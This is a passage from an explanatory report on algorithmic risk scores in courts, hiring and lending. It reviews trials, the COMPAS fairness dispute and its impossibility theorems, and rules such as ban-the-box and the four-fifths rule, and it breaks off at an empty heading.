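All of these figures are interim, and the records were still changing. In the slightly updated data that Ben-Michael and colleagues used, 18% of defendants missed court rather than the earlier 29%, although the conclusion stayed the same. The result also comes from one county. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the same data to simulate how judges with different biases would change the trial's estimated effect.

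The county began printing scores for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), came out four years later.

### When people overrule the score

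Laboratory experiments can isolate a score's effect on a person's prediction from the other pressures of a courtroom. Ben Green and Yiling Chen paid online workers to predict defendants' behaviour from short descriptions, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that people who saw the estimate predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. When they departed from the estimate, they were more likely to raise the predicted risk for Black defendants, as the CCC also noted. A fair score can therefore lead to unfair decisions. However, a judge with a defendant in the room may behave differently from an online worker reading a description.

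In another experiment, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, people changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases.

The study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang comes closer to real decisions. Cases were assigned to judges at random, so the researchers could compare the results of judges who saw similar defendants and the same algorithm but overruled it differently. Most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, as Grove and Meehl would have predicted, but a minority did better.

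To find out, Angelova and colleagues collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm hadn't used. The judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will get into trouble. So some judges seem to notice facts like Meehl's broken leg, while others react to facts that only look important. The sample had only 62 judges, so the successful group was very small and may not be typical of good judges elsewhere.

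This result seems to conflict with Dane County, where the judge did better than the recommendation, but the tools and thresholds were different. A tool that recommends cash bail for 36% of people will produce many false positives, so it will do badly on a measure that counts both kinds of error equally. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations were too severe unless a new crime is much worse than unnecessary bail. A county that considers a new crime much worse might prefer the recommendations to the judge's decisions.

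Perhaps an algorithm should replace judges' decisions only where judges make predictable mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of the New York bail data in which Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. In another simulation, replacing only the decisions where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving everything to the judges. The results of replacing every decision were ambiguous and depended on how much weight each kind of error got. No court has tried replacing only the mistaken decisions.

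Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the whole field that scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A 2019 review they discuss combined 22 studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. It found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37% when courts or agencies used a tool, enough to lower a rate of 50% to about 39%, and that the odds of reoffending fell by 15%. The studies with stronger designs, in Virginia and Dane County, found no such benefits.

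Judges' attitudes may explain some of this. *Judging Risk* found that judges vary widely in how they use risk assessments and disagree about whether they belong in sentencing. So far, the evidence from American courts points to software having too little influence on officials, despite the common fear that they will defer to it without thinking.

### Trials in hiring

Employers can test scores more easily than courts can, because interviews cost little and nobody has a right to one. The economist Bo Cowgill ran a trial at a company hiring for white-collar technical jobs. Software trained on earlier applications selected promising candidates, who were then randomly assigned to go straight to an interview or through the usual human screening.

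The candidates the software chose were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept it. They were also more productive once hired. Many came from less prestigious colleges, had no employee referral or lacked the usual experience.

Cowgill argues that the software could correct the biased decisions it was trained on because the old screeners were inconsistent. They usually turned down unconventional candidates but let some through almost at random, and the software could learn from how those people performed. If the screeners had rejected every such candidate, the software would have had no record of their performance to learn from. St George's program could not correct bias this way because it learned only from the selectors' grades.

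The trial is strong evidence for that company's software, but it covers one employer and one kind of job. It also tested the software only on applicants the software had already rated highly, so it can't show how many good applicants the software missed.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman argue that an employer that always interviews the candidates with the highest predicted success never learns about people unlike those it has hired before. To correct this, they add a bonus to each candidate's score based on how uncertain the prediction is.

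Suppose a firm has interviewed 5,000 people from familiar backgrounds and hired 12% of them. It has interviewed only 20 people from another background and hired two, or 10%. The standard error of the hiring rate is about half a percentage point for the first group and nearly seven points for the second. Adding one standard error to each rate gives 12.5% and 16.7%, so the firm interviews someone from the second group next. If it has interviewed 500 people from that group and still hires only 10%, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the total to 11.3%. The firm then favors the first group because of what it learned from those interviews, not because of an assumption.

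Li and colleagues tested this on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. An ordinary prediction model would have chosen candidates more likely to be hired than those the recruiters had picked, but far fewer Black or Hispanic candidates. The model with the bonus also improved on the recruiters' choices, and it selected a more diverse group. However, this was a simulation, so the researchers had to estimate how applicants without an interview would have done. They also measured quality by whether the firm hired someone, which depends on its interviewers' judgement.

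In a much larger trial from 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then read or heard the interviews and decided whom to hire. The trial therefore tested only AI interviewing, though it is often cited as evidence for automated hiring.

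With AI interviews, 12% more applicants got offers, 18% more started work, and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Since the last two increases are nearly equal, the share of new workers who stayed for 30 days was about the same. The firm benefited by finding more people it was willing to hire, without a visible fall in quality.

When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. The transcripts suggest that the AI drew out more relevant information, but it didn't score or reject anyone. The trial therefore supports using software to collect evidence for a human decision, but doesn't show that software should make the decision. Thirty days is also a short time to judge a worker.

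### Lending and the applicants nobody observes

Many lenders let software decide without a loan officer, so overrides matter less in lending than in court. Economists have instead studied whether automated lending reduces racial gaps and whether the software can be improved using its past errors.

Robert Bartlett and colleagues examined American mortgage rates in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy a loan, they cover the lender against default for a fee that depends mostly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The study used this arrangement because differences in default risk shouldn't explain why one borrower pays more than another in the same fee category.

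In the 2019 working paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a house, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 loan. The gap was about 40% smaller at lenders that relied on algorithms. People still quote the 40% figure, but the version published in 2022 found a less favourable result. Algorithmic lenders had a similar gap to other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and a smaller one only on some government-insured loans. Borrowers also choose their lenders, so even a smaller gap might reflect who applies online rather than the algorithm's effect.

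More powerful models can also widen gaps between racial groups. *Predictably Unequal?*, by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, uses American mortgage records to compare a traditional model for predicting default with a machine-learning one. The new model was more accurate, but it was less likely to lower the estimated risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others. In a simulated market, differences in interest rates grew both between racial groups and within them, mainly because the new model could fit patterns of risk more flexibly, rather than because it could infer borrowers' race. The study is limited because its data cover only people who got a mortgage, and its interest rates come from a model of how lenders would compete.

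Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found a different cause of unequal lending in *How Costly Is Noise?*. Credit scores are less reliable for minority and low-income borrowers, mostly because their files contain less information, which a better formula can't supply. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gaps in approval rates. That estimate depends on their model of lenders' behaviour, and nobody can test it directly without collecting the missing data.

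Unreliable data do the most damage when the score also determines whose outcomes are recorded. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) gives an example that fits a lender who approves anyone who seems more likely than not to repay. Out of 100 people in a disadvantaged group, 70 would repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of those 70 as defaulting. Only 42 people appear to repay, which is fewer than half, so the lender refuses all 100. Next year's training data then contain no new loans to such people, so the lender repeats the mistake however often it updates the model.

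A lender may see no sign in its own data that its model performs poorly on the whole population. In one simulation, the starting data lacked good borrowers from a group that made up 15% of the population, and the model refused everyone in that group in every later round. On the data the lender had collected, the model ranked a good borrower above a bad one 81% of the time, slightly better than a model trained on representative data. On the whole population, it did so only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the other model.

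Chien and colleagues suggest that lenders either approve at random some applicants they would otherwise refuse, as Monedo did, or tell applicants what to change to be approved. Advice works only if the change makes repayment more likely. Paying off an old debt might do that, but opening an extra account to raise a score probably won't. Random approval is more reliable, though it gives some people loans they can't repay. These findings come from computer simulations, which show how the loop can trap people but not how many real borrowers it has trapped.

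### Where scores have earned a place

The results are best in hiring, where the employer could accept the software's choice at a stage where mistakes did little harm. If Cowgill's software sent an unsuitable candidate to interview, the company lost a few hours, and interviewers could still reject that person. This supports using a tested score to give more people an interview, especially people whom recruiters tend to overlook. It gives much less support to automatic rejection, since an employer learns nothing about the people it turns away, and none to a résumé filter that nobody has checked against how workers perform.

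Courts cannot experiment as easily, and judges have aims that a risk score does not measure. The trials give little reason to expect that showing judges a score will reduce crime or the number of people in jail. Making the score binding might do more. Simulations for Virginia suggest that this would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A court that still wants to use a score should first decide which errors it is trying to prevent, then run a trial large enough to detect a modest benefit.

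Lenders make too many small decisions to do without scores, and they have the money and records to test those scores. The research suggests that they would help refused borrowers more by collecting more data on applicants with little credit history and lending to a few applicants who score below the threshold than by fitting a more complicated model to the same data.

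## Which unequal errors are unfair? The dispute over COMPAS

After deciding which errors matter most, a court still has to consider who bears them. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida, was biased against Black defendants because its mistakes hurt them more often. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally reliable for Black and White defendants. The same records supported both claims, and researchers soon proved that a score can rarely be fair in both senses.

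### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters got their figures. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched them to court, jail and prison records by name and date of birth, then checked 400 cases and found errors in about 4%. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

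COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as "higher risk". Its main comparison covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
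| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were far more likely to have a low score. Some critics objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, an even larger ratio.

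### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's researchers pointed out in response that people with a higher-risk label had roughly the same chance of reoffending whether they were Black or White (last row of the table). They also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar for the two groups (64% and 67%).

The researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS by comparing people with the same score, and found that Black and White defendants reoffended at similar rates. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. For example, 60% of White defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

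These arguments use three different definitions of fairness, which *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) states precisely. Let S be a person's score and t the threshold, so that anyone with S > t gets a higher-risk label. Let Y be 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the share of people with score s who reoffend.

- **Calibration:** P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the same in both groups for every score s.
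- **Predictive parity:** P(Y = 1 | S > t), the share of flagged people who reoffend, is the same in both groups. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
- **Equal error rates:** P(S > t | Y = 0), the false positive rate (FPR), is the same in both groups, and so is P(S ≤ t | Y = 1), the false negative rate (FNR).

A calibrated score can lack predictive parity. Suppose half of the people with a score of 6 reoffend and 80% of those with a score of 9 do, whatever their group. If one group's flagged people are evenly split between 6s and 9s, 65% of them will reoffend. If three-quarters of the other group's flagged people have 6s and the rest have 9s, the figure is 57.5%. A similar difference in the distribution of scores may help explain why the figures in Broward were 63% and 59%.

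Mitchell and colleagues observe that these definitions reflect different points of view. A judge who sees a defendant's score wants to know what share of people with that score will reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the court is to treat him as if he were, and whether that depends on his race.

### Why a score can't satisfy everyone

Chouldechova shows that the four quantities in the dispute are tied together. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. The score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of the reoffenders. Since these true positives make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, the number of false positives must be (1 − PPV)/PPV times as large. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

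FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the people a tool flags as high risk are equally likely to reoffend in two groups (equal positive predictive value), and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each (equal false negative rate). If the groups reoffend at different rates, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged (the false positive rate) must differ. For example, consider two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 300 people reoffend. If 60% of the people flagged in each group reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders, then it flags 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first group (40%) and 120 of the 700 in the second (17%).

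| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged (so that 60% reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Nobody in this example treated the groups differently on purpose. The group with the higher base rate has more reoffenders to flag, so it also gets more mistaken flags, spread over fewer people who don't reoffend. In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so COMPAS could not have had both predictive parity and equal error rates. When base rates differ, a score can have both only if its flags are never wrong, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

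*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves, without a threshold. Its first condition is a stricter form of calibration, in which 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and so on for every score. The other two are that both groups have the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average score among people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

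A short calculation shows why. For each group, let p be the base rate of reoffending, x the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group must equal the base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. For example, if x is 0.3 and y is 0.7, the base rate must be 50%. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, because x/(1 − y) is then undefined and the base rates can differ.

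Neither exception is much help to a court. Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly, and if base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same number. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue for keeping a single threshold and accepting unequal error rates. As in lending, the threshold depends on how harmful each of the two errors is relative to the other. Here, it is the risk of violent crime above which the benefit of jailing a defendant outweighs the harm. A court gets the largest total benefit by jailing everyone above that threshold and nobody below it. If it uses a different threshold for each race, it will release some defendants while jailing others who are less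 dangerous.

They estimated the effects of doing this with data on 3,377 Broward defendants and their own model of violent reoffending, which did not use race. Under every rule they compared, the court would jail 30% of defendants. With a single risk threshold, it would jail 40% of Black and 18% of White defendants. Among people who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it would jail 32% of Black and 14% of White defendants. Equalising those false positive rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of those in jail would be people whom the single threshold would have released. Jailing equal shares of each race would increase violent crime by an estimated 9%.

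A single threshold also has a legal advantage. Treating two equally risky people differently because of their race would probably face strict scrutiny, American courts' most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

But a single threshold is only as fair as the scores it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how someone could use one to discriminate. Suppose 20 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 White defendants will reoffend, and a court jails anyone whose estimated risk is at least 30%. An official studies the Black defendants' records closely and rates 40 of them at 10%, 40 at 20% and 20 at 40%. He ignores the White defendants' records and rates every White defendant at 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups, but the court jails 20 Black defendants and no White ones.

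They found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately. But carelessness can have the same effect, and their model predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS did, so COMPAS was not making full use of the available facts. A regulator therefore has to check what information the developer left out, and for whom, as well as whether the score is calibrated.

The argument also depends on jail being equally harmful to every defendant. Jailing a mother who is her children's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without dependants, so a court sometimes has good reason to treat people with the same score differently.

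### Equal error rates

The case for equal error rates is strongest when the label leads to punishment. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk label lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, the average gap in added time between Black and White defendants who don't reoffend is that amount times the difference in their false positive rates. At the rates in ProPublica's table, a label that added ten months would add an average of 4.5 months for Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 2.3 months for White defendants who didn't. Black defendants who did reoffend would also serve about two months more, on average, than White defendants who did, because COMPAS labeled a larger share of them higher-risk.

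If the label brings help instead, such as a place on a drug treatment programme, the same error rates favour the group that is flagged more often. Whether a difference in false positive rates is evidence of harm therefore depends on how the court treats the people who are flagged.

Since the identity rules out equalizing the PPV and both error rates, Chouldechova considers which inequality to accept. A court could keep the PPV equal and match the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates differ. With the Broward figures, the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28% it actually missed. Chouldechova thinks it may be better to give up equal PPV, if necessary by setting a different threshold for each group.

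But then the same label would imply a different risk of reoffending for each group. If both groups had had COMPAS's overall error rates (a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37%), about 67% of flagged Black defendants and 56% of flagged White defendants would have reoffended. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the label less seriously for a White defendant, and doing so would undo some of the correction.

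Equalizing false positive rates also doesn't necessarily help anyone. A court could raise the rate for White defendants to 45%, the same as for Black defendants, by jailing more White defendants who would not have reoffended, and no Black defendant would be better off.

### Welfare, and treating like people alike

Judging a policy by its effects on people's lives avoids that absurd result and suggests remedies other than adjusting the score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone so that fewer people go to jail, and replacing jail with community supervision. Chouldechova's formula implies that if a higher-risk label meant a week of extra supervision instead of ten months in custody, the average gap between Black and White defendants who don't reoffend would fall from about two months to a day and a half, with no change in the error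 rates.

This approach requires comparing harms, as Stevenson and Mayson asked people to do with jail and crime. Even the policy with the least total harm can put most of that harm on one group.

Another proposal is to treat similar people similarly. Mitchell and colleagues call this metric fairness because it requires a metric, a measure of how alike two people are. The principle is hard to object to, but people disagree about the metric. Those who favour a single threshold consider two defendants alike if the evidence gives them the same risk, while those who favour equal error rates consider them alike if they will behave the same way in future. The second standard seems closer to what people deserve, but a court can't apply it to an individual because it doesn't know how he will behave.

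Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate about ten points higher for White defendants, roughly half the gap that COMPAS produced. The rates differed because the Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for White defendants. Part of the gap ProPublica found will therefore be acceptable to someone who thinks age is a legitimate reason to rate people differently, but not to someone who thinks young people deserve more mercy.

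### How well the evidence has held up

Both sides relied on rearrest, which is only a proxy for crime. Chouldechova points out that in 2015 American police solved 46% of the violent crimes and 19.4% of the property crimes they knew about. So some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives must have committed crimes without getting caught.

This matters most if police catch one group more often. Suppose they arrest 80% of reoffenders in one neighbourhood and 60% in another, and a score correctly gives one man from each a 30% chance of arrest. The first man's chance of reoffending is 37.5% (0.3/0.8) and the second's is 50% (0.3/0.6). The score is perfectly calibrated for arrests, but it rates the two men as equally dangerous. The false positive rate measured for the second man's neighbourhood will also be distorted, because more of the crimes there never enter the data.

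Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the problem is largely absent for violent crime, because the racial mix of people arrested for it is close to the mix of offenders that victims describe. This is somewhat reassuring about national averages but less so about any one county, because Fogliato and colleagues found large differences between police agencies even for violent offences.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in ProPublica's files. The records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could be followed for two full years. ProPublica dropped the people assessed after that date who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had.

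| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, White defendants | 39% | 30% |
| PPV, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| PPV, White defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, White defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| False negative rate, White defendants | 47.7% | 48.8% |

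ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and none of the extra 998 belonged to that group. The correction is more awkward for Northpointe, whose researchers used the same files without noticing the mistake. In the corrected data, about half of the people labelled higher-risk did not reoffend, and the gap in PPV between the groups grows from four points to six.

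ProPublica's other main claim is weaker. ProPublica used a statistical model to compare defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later behaviour, and concluded that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Rudin and colleagues object that ProPublica's model treated each year of age as having the same effect on the score, when COMPAS scores seem to change more with each year among young defendants. They suggest that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

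They appear to have misdescribed the model, since ProPublica's published results sort people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. But the bands have a similar weakness. A man of 26 and a man of 44 count as the same age, so if the Black defendants within a band were younger than the White defendants, some of the effect of age would look like an effect of race. Chouldechova's adjustment, which reduced the Black-to-White odds ratio for false positives from 2.6 to 1.7, does treat every year of age alike. These models don't establish how much of the gap comes from race itself.

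The data have other problems. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists objections by Bao and colleagues, including unreliable records of race and missing outcomes for people who were not released. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the files don't clearly show who was in jail before trial, and cites advice to stop using them to demonstrate new methods. Researchers still use them this way, as in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). A method that makes the Broward figures look fairer may not help defendants elsewhere.

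### Judges and regulators

None of these problems affects the mathematics, which applies however a prediction is made. A judge who jails some defendants as too dangerous and releases the rest is also flagging people. If base rates differ, the judge's decisions can't have both predictive parity and equal error rates unless everyone the judge jailed would have reoffended. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem.

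Abolishing COMPAS would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to see. ProPublica could compile its table because the county had recorded a risk score for each defendant, and judges don't usually record their own estimates of risk as numbers.

A regulator therefore shouldn't require calibration, predictive parity and equal error rates all at once, because no useful score could meet all three where base rates differ. It has to decide which matters most for each use. If a flag means jail, there is a strong case for limiting the false positive rate in every group. The people the score misses are the greater concern when a flag means an offer of help.

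But Northpointe could use the theorems to show only that some gap in error rates was unavoidable, not that a gap of 21 percentage points was. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the false positive rates were 23 points apart. A better score, with a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 20%, would cut the gap to 11 points. So would a PPV of 0.65 in the group with the higher base rate and 0.55 in the other, with the false negative rates still at 40%, although a developer might need a more accurate score to do this. A regulator could reasonably set a limit on each gap and ask a vendor whose score exceeds it to show that no better score is available.

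The theorems also treat base rates as fixed, but a government can try to change them. If support with work or housing lowered reoffending most in the groups where it is highest, the groups' base rates would move closer together, and their error rates could too.

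## Should the law control what goes into a score or what comes out?

Once a regulator has decided which unequal errors matter most, it needs a rule it can enforce. It can regulate inputs (the data, variables and methods a developer uses to build a score) or outputs (results such as the share of each group that gets hired). The CCC asked in 2019 when each kind of rule is preferable. American law has used both for decades, but since 2025 the federal government has been trying to drop many of its output rules.

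### Leaving race and sex out

The simplest input rule is a list of facts that nobody may use. American lenders can't consider an applicant's race or sex, and for most loans other than mortgages they can't even ask, as Kumar, Hines and Dickerson explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022). Many mortgage lenders, however, must ask for and report both, so that regulators can look for signs of discrimination.

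An inspector can check such a ban by reading the list of variables, but can't tell from the list whether another variable is standing in for the banned one. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two neighbourhoods.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 900, of whom 90 would default | 100, of whom 10 would default |
| Second group | 100, of whom 20 would default | 900, of whom 180 would default |
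| Overall default rate | 11% | 19% |

If the lender loses money when more than 15% of borrowers default, and it knows only where people live, it will refuse everyone in the south, which is 90% of the second group and 10% of the first. But in both places the default rate is 10% for the first group and 20% for the second, so where someone lives predicts default only because it predicts their group.

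Anyone who knew each applicant's group could discover this by comparing the two neighbourhoods within each group, but a lender that has never asked about group can't. The rules let lenders collect the information to test themselves if applicants volunteer it, but few lenders do. Kumar and colleagues cite the suggestion that lenders fear creating evidence for a lawsuit. In 2003 the Federal Reserve considered lifting the ban on asking, but decided against it partly because lenders might misuse the answers. Investigators have sometimes had to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses.

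The Federal Reserve's 2007 study of credit scores got around the problem by matching credit records to Social Security data. It found that scores affected racial groups differently, but concluded that the facts in credit files were not proxies for race. Kumar and colleagues think its definition of a proxy was limited. We also can't assume the result holds for newer models that use other facts, such as where someone went to college.

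### When less information makes things worse

Rules that remove a fact can also hurt the people they were meant to help. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, who are more likely than White men to have a record.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. They sent about 15,000 made-up online applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White men and whether he had a conviction. Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a record than applicants with one.

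At the companies that had to remove the question about convictions, White applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. The likely explanation is statistical discrimination. Employers who could no longer see who had a conviction seem to have guessed from applicants' names, and Black men without a record could no longer show that they had none.

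The experiment measured callbacks rather than jobs, and only for young men. But Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that these laws reduced the employment rate of young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points.

Both studies concern decisions by people who could see or guess an applicant's race. Race is harder to infer from data without names or addresses, so the effect might be smaller with software that never receives them. A regulator should still test what happens when it removes a fact, because the decision maker will put more weight on whatever is left.

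### Four places to regulate a score

Lists of banned facts regulate only the data. An input rule could also cover the outcome the score predicts, the model or the threshold.

Data rules can serve purposes other than preventing discrimination. For example, credit bureaus must drop most negative information after seven years, which gives borrowers a second chance even if an older default still helps predict repayment.

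Regulators have paid less attention to which outcome a score predicts, though that choice can matter more than any single variable. ImpactPro underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted medical costs, and an inspector who read only its list of variables could have missed that. A regulator doesn't need much statistics to ask a developer to justify the outcome. An employer, for instance, should be able to explain why its software counts anyone who stayed a year as a good worker.

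A rule about the model might require the developer to test it on people whose records were not used to build it, which Burgess never did with his Joliet table. A rule that prescribed a particular method would soon be out of date and might ban a more accurate score.

Thresholds are the easiest part to inspect, since each is a single number. Raising or lowering one can also affect groups differently. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in two groups, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. With a low threshold, 84% of the first group and 69% of the second pass. With a high threshold, 16% and 7% pass. The second group's pass rate falls from 82% of the first group's to 42%, although the test and the applicants are the same.

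An inspector who approved all four of these choices would still have to look at the results to find out how many people in each group are refused.

### From *Griggs* to the four-fifths rule

American courts began judging neutral hiring rules by their results in 1971, with *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Before the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, Duke Power had restricted Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the lowest-paid department. It then required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the requirement were doing those jobs well without a diploma.

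The Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not use a requirement that excluded Black applicants unless it was related to the job, whatever the employer had intended. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) notes that Congress wrote this rule into statute in 1991.

In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the law firm NT Lakis, these long served as the government's main guidance on showing that a hiring test is valid. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

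Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold, so the employer fails the test. It would have had to select at least 48 women to pass. The employer may have to explain the gap, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law.

### How the ratio can mislead

The rule ignores how many people applied, which makes it unreliable for small employers and too lenient for large ones.

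| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | Easily |
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | Fails | About one time in 100 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.83 | Passes | No |

The smallest employer would have passed if it had selected one more woman. An employer that tossed a coin for each of ten men and ten women would fail, against one sex or the other, about 56% of the time. The largest employer passes even though it would have selected 1,000 more women at the men's rate.

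The guidelines allowed for this problem by letting agencies disregard a large gap based on small numbers and act on a smaller one that was statistically and practically significant. An employer that only checks whether its software reports a ratio above 0.80 ignores these qualifications.

The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose the employer that selected 42 of 100 women had originally attracted only 50 women and selected 27 of them, or 54%. Its ratio was then 0.90, which passed the rule. It then advertised more widely and attracted another 50 women with less experience, of whom it selected 15. The employer now selects more women than before but fails the rule. The guidelines make some allowance for special recruiting, but an employer worried about its ratio still has a reason to avoid it. An employer that discourages women from applying can have a high ratio while employing very few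 women. The CCC lists this effect on who takes part among its open questions.

Kumar and colleagues explain that in lending cases, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, so comparing approval rates for everyone who applied is usually not enough. Limiting the comparison to qualified applicants removes some of the distortion, but the two sides then have to agree on what makes someone qualified. If they use the credit score itself, they assume that the score is fair, which is the point in dispute.

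### Three steps and a better model

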